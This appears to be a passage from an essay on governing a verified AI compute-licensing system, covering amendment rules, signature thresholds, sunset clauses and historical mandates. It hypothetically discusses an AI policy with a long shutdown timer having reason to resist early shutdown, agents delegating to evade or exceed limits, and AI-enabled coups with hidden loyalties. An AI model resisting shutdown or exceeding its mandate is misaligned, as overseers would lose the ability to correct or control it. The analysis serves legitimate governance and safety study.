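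The Congolese army and the brigade defeated M23 that November, so the expansion worked as its defenders had promised. But the Council kept renewing the brigade's mandate in nearly the same words for more than ten years, and M23 took up arms again and recaptured Goma in January 2025. As this case shows, a mandate widened in honest response to failure can outlast the emergency that justified it and still not end the danger.

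### Letting others write the rules

If a limit has to change every year, the governments behind the system probably won't want to negotiate each change. Under the MIRI treaty, the head of the technical body could immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved it.

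An official with this power would have a strong reason to lower the limits. The official would be blamed if a limit was too high and a catastrophe followed, whereas a limit that was too low might only cost a university a project that could have failed anyway. The US law of 2001 left a similar choice to the president through the words "he determines", which let him identify the people responsible for the attacks.

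The Open Agency Architecture goes further, because the top-level policy writes the specifications for the narrower agents. Kolly and Segerie give example time limits of a week for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow agents. If 1,000 such agents work at once and each gets a new specification every minute, the system writes 1.44 million specifications a day, more than any committee could read.

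If the world model describes the narrow agents correctly, the proof should prevent the policy from evading a limit that people have written down by delegating to those agents. That makes the proof a stronger check than Congress had on the president.

The policy can do anything the specification doesn't forbid. Suppose the specification requires the system to block unlicensed runs and doesn't mention privacy. The policy might assign one agent to check shipping records for hidden chips and another to read chip dealers' private messages, even though nobody in the coalition voted to read anyone's messages. Kolly and Segerie describe further limits that would help, such as confining each agent to one part of its environment, requiring several policies to agree before they act, and respecting the boundaries of existing entities. People would have to write those limits too, before the system did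 something they had failed to rule out.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The three mandates are poor evidence of how often expansion happens, because they are well known partly for having expanded. In 1991 a coalition with UN authority to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the area drove out the Iraqi army and stopped, without marching on Baghdad. (Twelve years later, the American and British governments cited the same resolution when they invaded Iraq.)

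They also grew through reinterpretation. Officials changed what they took the 2001 law to mean without changing its words, and outsiders sometimes learned of a new reading only years later. To expand a verified system's mandate, someone has to change the specification, the world model or the software, so a published log would show each expansion as it happened.

The same flexibility lets people read a mandate narrowly. Germany kept its aircraft out of the Libyan campaign, a president can decide not to use an authority that his lawyers say he has, and a pilot can refuse to drop a bomb. But a licensing system whose limit has fallen too far will keep blocking harmless runs until somebody edits it.

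Wars are expensive and kill people, so governments have to keep persuading voters, soldiers and allies that a wider mandate is worth it. Lowering a compute limit takes very little sacrifice from the deployers. The burden falls on people without licences, and the change can take effect in every computing centre on the same day.

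## Rules for amending a specification

An amendment rule sets who may change a specification, by what majority and after what delay. A published log can show everyone an edit, and a new proof can show that the system obeys the edited text, but neither determines which edits take effect. In the licensing system, the amendment rule determines how the limit of 10²⁷ operations can be changed and how a university could be added to the list.

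The people who draft an amendment rule have to settle at least the following:

- **Who can propose a change.** If only the deployers can, the signatories may never get to vote on the university's case, however many of them would support it.
- **Who ratifies it.** This could be a board, the governments in the coalition, a panel of citizens or several of these in turn.
- **What majority it needs.**
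- **How long people must wait** between the publication of a change and the moment it takes effect.
- **What nobody can change,** such as a ban on releasing engineered pandemics.
- **Whether loosening the specification takes more votes than tightening it.**

The power to propose amendments is easy to overlook. davidad's plan for a stabilisation system includes an agenda-setting system that would help representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. Whoever configures that system could keep the licence list out of the negotiations without a vote.

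The rule for amending a specification must also cover changes to the rule itself. If amendments require eight signatures but six signatories can rewrite that requirement, six are enough to amend the specification. Hungary's constitution had this weakness. Amending it took two-thirds of parliament, but a clause from the 1990s required four-fifths to agree on the procedure for writing a new one. In April 2010 the Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote and, under the electoral system, 68% of the seats. Fidesz used its two-thirds majority to repeal the four-fifths clause, and a year later its alliance passed a new constitution by itself.

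### Loosening and tightening

A verifier can check whether a change tightens a specification, so an amendment rule could automatically require five votes out of nine to tighten it and seven to loosen it. That sounds prudent, because a specification that is too strict seems less dangerous than one that is too loose.

A rule that requires five signatories to tighten a specification and seven to loosen it can make it easier to extend the system's control over other people than to reduce it. The licensing specification, for example, requires the system to block unlicensed runs above a limit. Lowering that limit from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ operations makes the system block more runs, so it counts as tightening and needs only five signatories. Raising it again would take seven. Mandates already tend to widen, and this rule would make that easier.

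The drafters could reverse the rule and require seven votes for any change that gives the system more power over outsiders. Then five signatories could raise the limit, which might allow a dangerous run. Someone who mainly fears a catastrophe will want the original rule, and someone who mainly fears the deployers will want the reversed one. Requiring seven votes to move the limit in either direction favours whatever number the deployers started with.

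Some changes tighten a specification in one respect and loosen it in another. Replacing one company on the list with another, for example, blocks some runs that the old list allowed and allows some that it blocked. Signatories could split the change into two votes. Under the five-and-seven rule, five votes would then be enough to remove a company, but restoring it would take seven.

### Proving that nobody can skip the procedure

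"No change without six of nine signatures and a sixty-day delay" is a property that engineers can prove.

Each signatory holds a private key for signing texts, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. The system stores the current specification, the nine public keys and a log, which records the exact text of each proposal and the time it was entered. An installation program replaces the specification only if the log contains valid signatures on the proposed text from at least six different keys and sixty days have passed since the proposal was entered.

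The theorem is that in every state the system can reach, the installed specification is either the original or one that met both conditions. This is true at the start, and each later step keeps it true because the only step that changes the specification checks the conditions first. The hard part is showing that no other software can write to the file.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is trying to build tools for this kind of work. In her thesis, Ammann describes a database that would accept a new entry only with a proof that the entry keeps the required properties. An amendment would be a new entry, so it would need such a proof. The database would also preserve the history of each specification, including abandoned drafts.

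The theorem assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that the clock is right and that the key holders know what they are signing. In February 2025, thieves whom the FBI identified as North Korean took about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. A program released the money only when several people had signed. The thieves altered the web page the signers used so that it showed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different instruction. The program followed its rule, and the instruction took effect at once. A day's delay might have saved the money by giving people time to compare what the signers had seen with what they had signed.

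### Capture and blocking

If a change needs k signatures out of n, k signatories can force a change and n − k + 1 can block one. With nine signatories and a threshold of six, six signatories can capture the system and four can block an amendment. If the threshold is eight, two can block an amendment.

The last two columns of the table give the chance that enough signatories are corrupt to force a change, and the chance that enough are corrupt to block one. Both assume that each signatory has a 10% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others.

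| Signatures required | Can force a change | Can block a change | Chance of capture | Chance of obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.09% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 0.8% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 1 in 330,000 | 5.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 12 million | 22.5% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 61.3% |

The numbers in the second and third columns always add up to ten, so each additional person needed for capture means one fewer is needed for obstruction. With more signatories, both numbers can be higher. With 21 signatories and a threshold of 14, capture takes 14 people and obstruction takes eight.

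The weakest assumption here is that the signatories vote independently. If three governments appoint three signatories each, and each government's appointees vote together, the nine signatories effectively cast three votes. Any two governments can then force a change at a threshold of six, and any one can block a change at a threshold of seven.

The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, shows what can happen in the bottom row. An amendment needed the agreement of all thirteen states. In 1781 Congress, which had war debts and no power to tax, asked for the power to levy a 5% duty on imports. Rhode Island blocked the proposal in 1782, and New York blocked a second attempt in 1786. The 1787 Philadelphia convention was supposed to propose revisions to the Articles. The delegates instead wrote a new constitution and, ignoring an amendment rule that was too strict, declared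 that nine states would be enough to bring it into force.

### How long constitutions last

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied this problem in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), which covers constitutions written since 1789. Half of them lasted no more than about 19 years. Elkins and his colleagues found that constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, if more groups took part in writing them, and if they were more detailed. When circumstances change, people who can't amend a constitution have more reason to replace it.

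This is a correlation across very different countries, and a stable country may find it easier both to keep a constitution and to amend it calmly. Ginsburg and Melton later qualified the finding themselves in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), which reported that a country's habits of amendment, measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution, predicted the rate of amendment better than the formal difficulty did. If that is right, the choice between requiring six votes and seven may matter less than whether the signatories expect to make changes.

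The United States Constitution is one of the hardest to amend and the oldest still in force. It has lasted partly because judges have adapted it by reinterpreting words such as "commerce" and "equal protection". A formula cannot be reinterpreted in this way, so a specification probably depends more on its amendment rule than a constitution does. If the rule is too strict, people who want a change will look for other ways to get it, such as editing the world model.

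A constitution can also last for a century and be unjust throughout, and the data can't show whether the flexible constitutions were fairer.

### Who chose the signatories

The proof about six signatures and sixty days holds for any nine keys, just as the proof about the licensing system holds for any licence list. The keys could belong to judges from nine countries or to nine employees of one company. Proving the amendment rule therefore moves the question from who can edit the list to who chose the signatories.

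The rules also need to cover how signatories are replaced, because people die, retire and lose elections. If the six votes that can amend the specification can also replace a signatory, six allies can replace the other three, leaving nobody who could block them. If each signatory names a successor, the original choice of signatories shapes the group indefinitely.

An amendment rule could name offices instead of people, for example the heads of nine national regulators. Elections would then eventually change who holds the keys. But a computer can't observe who won an election, so someone would have to certify each new office-holder, and the system would depend on that person most after a coup or a disputed result.

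Bachmann and colleagues want each group's weight to be decided democratically, and suggest that a deliberative council advised by experts could do this. Someone would have to choose the council and the experts. Political philosophers call the general difficulty the boundary problem. A group can't vote on who belongs to it without first knowing who may vote.

Every constitution has had this problem, including those that people now regard as legitimate. Some ways of choosing a body's members are clearly better than others. Selection by lot is harder to rig than appointment, and outsiders can get seats even if they had no part in creating the body. People may also come to accept a body whose origins were irregular, as Americans did after 1787. The proof doesn't cover how members are chosen or whether people accept the body.

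The question of who may amend the rules is more urgent for a stabilisation system than for most institutions. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects third parties for better or worse, when those people can't reasonably opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify such a process. A university whose training run the system blocks is a third party, and it can't escape a worldwide system by moving the run to another country.

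### Six levels of handing over a decision

Ovadya and his colleagues also supply a scale for how far an authority has given up a decision. They call it the Democracy Levels, and they modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. Their own illustration is a set of rules on persuasion by AI systems. Applied to the limit of 10²⁷ operations, the levels look like this:

- **Level 0:** The deployers set the limit.
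- **Level 1:** When the deployers feel like it, they ask a representative panel for advice, and they interpret the advice as they wish.
- **Level 2:** The panel writes the exact new limit. It takes effect unless the deployers amend or veto it by a procedure that they fixed beforehand.
- **Level 3:** The panel's limit is binding, provided that it is feasible and within the panel's remit.
- **Level 4:** A binding panel meets automatically when a stated condition holds, such as a halving of the compute needed to train a given model.
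- **Level 5:** Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such panels meet.

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. The social media company Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its content moderation, though not to represent the public. The Board is at Level 4 for individual posts, where its rulings are binding, and at Level 1 for broader policy, where its opinions don't bind Meta. A stabilisation system could give a panel real power over appeals from individual companies and none over the limit.

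A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if a panel is badly informed or unrepresentative, making its decisions binding locks in poor ones. They therefore suggest assessing the process before giving it more power, including whether the authority is technically and legally able to bind itself. Companies usually lack the technical ability. A verified system could provide it, because a proof can show that the panel's signature is necessary and sufficient for a change.

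Choosing the size of the panel involves a trade-off. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), small groups deliberate better but are less representative and reach fewer people, while referendums and public consultations involve more people in less depth. Ireland combined the two approaches on abortion. A Citizens' Assembly of 99 randomly selected people and a chair heard evidence and recommended reform in April 2017. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendation, and about 66% of voters approved the constitutional change in May 2018. A specification for the whole world could not be ratified this way because no global electorate exists.

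### Turning opinions into a specification

A panel or board also needs a way to combine its members' opinions. For numbers, Bachmann and colleagues suggest rules based on the median. If nine signatories want limits of 1, 3, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50 and 100, in units of 10²⁶ operations, the median is 10, or 10²⁷ operations. It stays at 10 even if the most cautious signatory exaggerates and says 0.01. An average would be much easier to manipulate, because it would jump from about 22 to about 122 if the most permissive signatory said 1,000.

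Setting the limit at the median gives the existing number no advantage, which is attractive if the deployers chose that number unfairly. But the limit would move whenever the person in the middle changed their mind, and five allies could set it wherever they liked. The method doesn't work for a list of names, because names have no median.

Another approach is to look for an option that everyone accepts. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes algorithms that propose random mixtures of deployments, receive only yes-or-no answers from each stakeholder, and either find a mixture that everyone approves or certify that none exists. In its example, a company sends 90% of its traffic to a powerful but risky model and 10% to a robust one.

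Two teams that would each reject a different model may both accept a mixture of the two. Suppose a powerful but risky model gives 10 harmful answers per million and a robust model gives none. A safety team that accepts at most 9 per million rejects the risky model, and a product team that wants the risky model to handle at least 90% of requests rejects the robust one. Both accept a mixture that sends 90% of requests to the risky model, because it gives 9 harmful answers per million. If the product team insists on 95%, the rate rises to 9.5 per million and no mixture satisfies both teams.

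Mixtures suit a company that handles millions of small requests. They suit a stabilisation system less well, because a government that rejects a specification is unlikely to find a 10% chance of living under it more acceptable. When the algorithm certifies that no agreement exists, the old specification presumably stays in force, which benefits whoever wrote it.

In davidad's plan, the stakeholders would vote using a record of how their stated preferences had changed, kept in a version-control system like the one for the world model. Such a record would help people decide when to demand a change, as would the public libraries of specifications that Dantas and colleagues suggest.

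### ARIA's funding for deliberation

The British government has paid for research on these questions. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2024) offered £3.4 million, about 6% of the Safeguarded AI budget, to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social sciences. It asked for tools that let groups deliberate over safety specifications, mathematical methods for resolving their differences, and decision procedures that AI research organisations could write into their bylaws. The projects were to begin in March 2025 and last up to 18 months.

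Ammann's programme chose six teams:

- The Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law.
- The Meaning Alignment Institute is building a research field around better formal models of society.
- The Centre for Future Generations studies AI-enabled governance for AI research organisations.
- The University of Birmingham and the German research centre CISPA work on verifying safety without exposing private information.
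- The University of Warwick leads a project on aggregating people's safety preferences.
- The AI & Democracy Foundation, where Ovadya works, is developing deliberative specifications and the infrastructure for them.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a paper from the Warwick project, applies social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting and other group decisions, to collective consent. The AI & Democracy Foundation says on its web page *Adoption* that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications, but the page gives no results. So far, the public record includes research on how people could write a specification together, but no specification written through a public process and then used by a verified system.

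The call also included plans for a second phase, expected to open around late 2026, with £1 million for studying the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society. The web page for Ammann's programme lists only a cybersecurity call as open. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann calls the half of the programme that includes this work "fully funded", so it is unclear whether the £1 million is still on offer. She keeps the ambition, writing that if the work succeeds, specifications will reflect something close to what the affected publics "would endorse on reflection".

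### When AI companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran the best-known experiment in public input, Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles it calls a constitution. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to roughly represent the adult population, used an online tool to propose principles and vote on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

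Anthropic kept the statements that had support across the main opinion groups and turned them into a public constitution, which overlapped with its own by about half. It then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

The experiment shows that ordinary people can write usable principles with no obvious loss in the model's ability. But seeking consensus filters out the hard cases. Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley?* notes that the final version included clauses against encouraging discrimination by gender or race, but questions whether democratic consensus on such a divisive subject is likely. A licence list would consist almost entirely of hard cases, because every name on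 it benefits one organisation and disadvantages another.

Anthropic also kept the final say. Its staff removed duplicate statements, rewrote some of the others and used the result to train a research model. Anthropic later used one clause to train a model that customers use. Ovadya and colleagues rate this as a move from Level 0 to Level 1, and say it could have counted as Level 2 if Anthropic had set in advance its criteria for editing and rejecting statements.

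Companies have continued to ask outsiders for input while keeping the final decision. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and had adopted some of the changes their answers suggested. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts. These documents are instructions for training, and no proof connects them to what a model does, but they suggest how companies behave when nothing obliges them to go beyond Level 1.

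### When the authors loosen their own rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more capable. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't meet its own safety requirements in time. Under a later version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. That version required no waiting period, and nobody outside the company could refuse a change.

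In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the policy's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that Anthropic made the change about a week before it first applied that standard to a model.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

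Anthropic has a serious argument for removing its pledge to pause. If the most careful company stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and the world may be no safer. But such a pledge only matters when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and competition is the main one. Anthropic removed the pledge when it came closest to constraining the company, and the policy's own amendment rule allowed it. Because the policy was public, outsiders noticed both changes and could object, but they had no vote.

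A company's promise about its own conduct is weaker than a proven limit on a machine, so this case doesn't show that a verified amendment rule would fail in the same way, but it does suggest that similar loosening is likely if the deployers are also the signatories. Requiring an independent body's consent to any loosening would have helped, unless the company had responded by abandoning the policy altogether.

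People who have tried to seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and enough refusals could stop them. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) warn that a few leaders could replace the people they would otherwise need with AI systems that are loyal to them personally, perhaps in secret. They recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping anyone, including the heads of the company or government that runs them, to seize power illegitimately. They also recommend audits to detect hidden loyalties.

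The strength of an amendment rule also depends on who maintains the licensing system. If human engineers maintain it, an order to install a specification with only four signatures goes to people who might refuse or call a journalist. If AI systems maintain it, the rule has to bind those systems too, or the owner can tell them to replace the installation program. A proof about the program does not protect against someone installing a different one, so outsiders would need a way to check which program is running.

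### Errors that remain in force

Slow amendment can be dangerous. A specification for a new kind of system will contain mistakes, and a rule that requires six signatures and a sixty-day wait keeps each mistake in force for at least that long.

Something like this happened in September 2021, when Compound, a lending program that runs on Ethereum, installed an amendment that its token holders had approved. An error in the amendment made the program give some users far too many of its own tokens. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, explained that nobody could switch the payments off, because any change to the program had to go through a seven-day process. At first about $80 million worth of tokens was at risk, and a few days later a further transfer into the program exposed roughly another $65 million. A delay like this might have saved Bybit's money, but Compound's didn't catch the error and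 then prolonged the losses.

Much of the slowness in politics comes from disagreement rather than procedure. In 1971 the states took a hundred days to ratify the Twenty-sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which lowered the voting age to 18. Under the same rule, they took from 1789 to 1992 to ratify the Twenty-seventh, on congressional pay. In reply to a similar objection, Ovadya and colleagues say that democratic processes can be very slow but needn't be if people invest in better ones. This is plausible, though few such processes have had to work in an emergency.

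A fixed delay adds risk even when everyone agrees on the amendment. If an error in the specification carries a 1% chance of catastrophe per year, waiting sixty days to correct it adds about 0.16%. That risk may be worth taking to give outsiders sixty days to read a change and raise the alarm, or it may be far too high. It depends on how often errors turn up compared with attempts at capture, and nobody knows either rate for a system like this.

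The drafters can reduce the number of urgent changes by agreeing on some of them in advance. They could write in a formula that lowers the limit as training becomes more efficient, instead of fixing it at 10²⁷ operations, so that the signatories would not have to vote every year. Whoever measures efficiency would have a great deal of influence, since estimates of the gain in a single year range from about 2 to 60 times.

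They could also add a faster procedure for emergencies, such as three signatures and no delay. But if that procedure can change any part of the specification, someone trying to capture the system needs only three corrupt signatories instead of six, and can avoid the delay. With the same 10% chance of corruption per signatory, the chance that at least three of the nine are corrupt is 5.3%, compared with 0.006% for at least six.

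The fast procedure must therefore have very limited power. If the system mistakes a hospital's ordinary computing for a training run and cuts it off, for example, the amendment rule could let three signatories order the system to leave that one named site alone, up to a total of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Engineers could prove that the order has no other effect. The signatories could then restore the hospital's computing within minutes, and if they were corrupt, they could at most let one site at a time exceed the limit threefold. The drafters would also have to cap the number of such orders, because thirty orders for thirty sites would nearly abolish the limit.

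## Expiry dates and sunset clauses

An amendment takes effect only if enough people agree to it, whereas a sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless people agree to renew it. An end date looks like the simplest protection against a bad specification, because people who dislike the specification only have to wait for it to expire.

But "the licensing system ends on 1 January 2040" could refer to any of four things, and each can end while the others continue.

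| What expires | In the licensing system | What happens if nothing else expires |
|---|---|---|
| The running policy | The program that decides which runs to block | The deployers start a new program with the same limit and list |
| The specification | The limit of 10²⁷ operations and the list | The old program keeps enforcing the old text until somebody stops it |
| The deployers' authority | The treaty or law that lets them block other people's runs | The system keeps blocking runs, but illegally |
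| The infrastructure | Monitoring equipment, and chips that refuse unlicensed work | The deployers keep their authority but have to rebuild the equipment to use it |

Legislators usually set an expiry date only on the legal authority to act. That works for police officers, who stop searching homes when the law allowing it lapses because courts could throw out the evidence and householders could sue. Those consequences don't deter a program, which would still cut off an unlicensed run the day after the treaty behind the licensing system lapsed. Engineers could prevent this by making the program shut down unless the signatories have signed a renewal within the past year. They could also prove that it cannot keep running without one, much as they could prove that nobody can skip the amendment procedure.

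### A timer for the running policy

davidad's plan puts a date on the policy. davidad called his claim that a limited planning horizon can prevent lock-in the Time-Bounded Optimization Thesis, and was "pretty confident" of it.

The training method is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A system that could collect reward forever would have a reason to avoid being switched off. In the version Kolly and Segerie describe, the reward turns negative after a certain time if the system hasn't moved smoothly into a shutdown state.

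Suppose a system has a ten-minute task and can earn up to one point per second, so at most 600 points. If it is still running after ten minutes, it loses 600 million points. A policy whose chance of failing to stop is p can then expect at most

600 − 600,000,000 × p

points. If p is above one in a million, this is negative. A policy that does nothing and stops on time scores zero or more, so the best policy fails to stop with a chance of at most one in a million. A larger penalty lowers that chance further.

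The calculation assumes that some policy can be certain of stopping, and it applies only to the best possible policy. Training usually finds a worse one, which may behave differently in situations that training didn't include. In davidad's plan, the model checker would address this by proving that the trained network itself stops on time, although the proof would still depend on the world model, including its assumptions about the system's clock.

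Kolly and Segerie call the method a shutdown timer and distinguish it from a shutdown button. The system gains nothing by tricking an operator into not pressing a button, because the time runs out whatever the operator does. But a timer doesn't help anyone who wants to stop the system early. If the licensing system had a twenty-year timer and a government tried to switch it off in year three, the system would have seventeen years of reward to lose. It would then have a reason to resist, unless the specification or some other safeguard prevented that. A system with a ten-minute timer would have much less to gain from resisting and hardly any time to do it.

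This is a good reason to keep the limit short, but the published figures for the top-level policy range from a week (Kolly and Segerie) to "some number of decades" (davidad). Davidad wanted the founding coalition to weigh the harm of such a long lock-in against the time researchers would need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment.

The two figures could both be right if each policy ran for a week and the whole arrangement lasted for decades. Kolly and Segerie say that the time limit would allow people to restart everything if they didn't like the result. But stakeholders couldn't hold 1,043 serious weekly reviews over twenty years, so operators would soon be restarting the same policy every week under the same specification. The weekly limit would still stop any one policy from planning far ahead, but it wouldn't set a date on which anybody had to reconsider the excluded university's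 case.

### Equipment that outlasts the timer

A timer also leaves in place what the policy has already built. davidad's footnote on the initial period of planetary-scale building gives no date for dismantling the infrastructure.

Suppose the system spends its first three years having every new AI chip fitted with a device that blocks unlicensed runs. Seventeen years later the system shuts down on time, as its proof guaranteed. The devices still block unlicensed runs, and whoever holds their keys now controls the most important part of the system without being bound by its specification.

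Engineers could give the chips an expiry date too, and they would have two obvious designs to choose from:

- **A chip blocks unlicensed runs only if it has received a signed order to do so in the past 90 days.** If the signatories stop signing, all blocking ends within 90 days. But anyone who keeps the signal away from a warehouse of chips for 90 days can then train whatever they like.
- **A chip carries out large runs only if it has received a signed permit in the past 90 days.** Hiding the chips then gains nothing. But if the signatories stop signing, every large run in the world stops, including those of licensed companies.

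Before any government voted on renewing the system, hardware engineers would already have decided what happens if it lapses. If they had designed the hardware to run only with a current permit, refusing to renew the system would shut down much of the AI industry, and very few governments would dare.

The specification could instead require the policy to dismantle its own equipment, by including a condition that the world must meet at the end date, such as that no chip needs a licence to do any work. A proof could cover this if the world model described the chips well enough. The deployers would have to want this, even though it would make a later restart slow and expensive.

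### Who has to act

Suppose five governments run the licensing system and each has a veto. If their authority lapses unless they renew it, any one of them can end it by refusing, but if it lasts until they repeal it, any one of them can keep it going even when the other four want it to stop.

The effect of an expiry date depends on how divided the governments are. Suppose that renewal and repeal each need the agreement of all five governments, and that each government independently has a 90% chance of supporting the system in a given year. Renewal then succeeds with a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, and repeal with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each government has only a 10% chance of supporting the system, repeal still fails 41% of the time.

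Real governments influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but either default can lead to a bad result. The system that almost everyone wants would have only a 0.5% chance of lasting ten years if it had to be renewed yearly, while a system that almost nobody wants could easily survive the year if it had no expiry date.

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members with vetoes, and its sanctions on Iraq show what can happen without an expiry date. On 6 August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq and set no end date. After Iraq lost the war and left Kuwait in early 1991, the Council made lifting the sanctions conditional on disarmament, among other things.

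Ending the UN sanctions on Iraq required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could veto. From the mid-1990s, France and Russia pressed for relief. In November 1997, President Bill Clinton said the sanctions would be there "until the end of time or as long as he lasts", meaning Saddam Hussein, although the resolutions didn't require Saddam to leave office. Denis Halliday, who ran the UN's humanitarian work in Iraq, resigned in protest in 1998. The trade ban ended in May 2003, after an invasion had removed Saddam. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

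The sanctions may have kept Saddam from rebuilding his weapons, and a deadline might have encouraged him to wait for them to end. But the programme that let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine lasted only about 180 days at a time. If the Council didn't renew it, the relief would end and the trade ban would continue.

Lawyers call this problem the reverse veto. The UN Security Council learned from it and set a twelve-month limit on the arms embargo it imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in May 2000. The embargo ended on schedule.

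### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson made the general case for expiry in a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789. He argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no right to govern it. From French mortality tables he calculated that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, the people who had made a law would no longer be a majority, so every constitution and every law should expire. (With modern lifespans, his method would give well over thirty years.)

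Jefferson argued that the power of later generations to repeal laws would be enough only if a majority could always get its way without obstruction. In practice, he wrote, factions capture legislatures and private interests lead them astray, so a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal". The Security Council's members reached a similar view after Iraq.

Madison replied in February 1790. He worried that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each expiry might leave a period without government. He also pointed out that one generation may borrow for improvements that benefit the next, which can fairly be asked to help repay the debt. If laws on property lapsed on a known date, property would lose value beforehand, and people who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones.

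His alternative was tacit consent. If people could revoke a law and don't, he thought, we may infer that they accept it.

Inferring consent from a law's survival is reasonable where a majority can revoke the law. The inference fails for a licence list that any one of five governments can keep in force, because the other four may oppose it. It fails completely for a university in a country outside the coalition, which has no vote.

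Madison's worry about what happens as the expiry date approaches is harder to dismiss. A company that expected the licensing system to lapse in 2040 could spend 2039 buying chips and preparing a training run to start the day it lapsed. The lapse would then be more dangerous than if nobody had known it was coming.

### The PATRIOT Act

Six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. Because some of those powers were contentious, Congress set sixteen sections to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of the sixteen permanent in 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*.

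It gave a new expiry date to the other two, and to a surveillance power from 2004 that was also due to lapse. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains what the three did:

- "Roving" wiretaps let investigators follow a target who changed phones.
- The "lone wolf" provision let them watch a foreigner engaged in terrorism without showing a link to a foreign group.
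- Section 215 let them demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, where the earlier law had covered only four types of business record.

Congress moved the expiry date at least eight times between 2005 and 2019, sometimes by a few months. In the summer of 2013, journalists revealed that the National Security Agency had been using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The powers were due to expire on 1 June 2015, and this time the argument over renewal was serious enough that Congress missed the date. One day later it passed a law that extended the powers with new limits and ended the bulk collection.

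All three lapsed on 15 March 2020, and Congress had not renewed them when Liu wrote a year later. A clause in the law lets them continue for investigations begun and offences committed before that date, so some of the old power remained in use even after they expired.

Defenders and critics of sunset clauses can both cite this record. Fourteen powers became permanent at the first major renewal, and the other three lasted more than fifteen years. But the June 2015 expiry date forced Congress to vote after a scandal, and the new limits probably would not have passed so soon without it.

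### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without a separate court order for each target. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search those messages without a warrant.

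Congress renewed the law repeatedly. In 2024 the Senate missed the deadline and the law lapsed very briefly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The 2024 renewal put the FBI's internal rules for searching Americans' data into law. The FBI reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, although some of that fall came before the 2024 renewal.

Section 702 was due to expire again in April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*), and then from 30 April to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026). A three-year renewal with moderate reforms seemed possible. In early June, however, President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who normally support the law refused to renew it while Pulte was his choice, according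 to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). The law lapsed at the end of 12 June.

The expiry date let legislators react to a change in who would hold the power, even though the specification, so to speak, hadn't changed. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* quotes a November letter in which more than two dozen civil-society groups made the general point that no member of Congress "knows who will occupy the White House" in the years ahead. Nor does anyone know who will hold the offices that would run a stabilisation system, which may be the best argument for putting an expiry date on the deployers' authority even when nobody objects to the specification.

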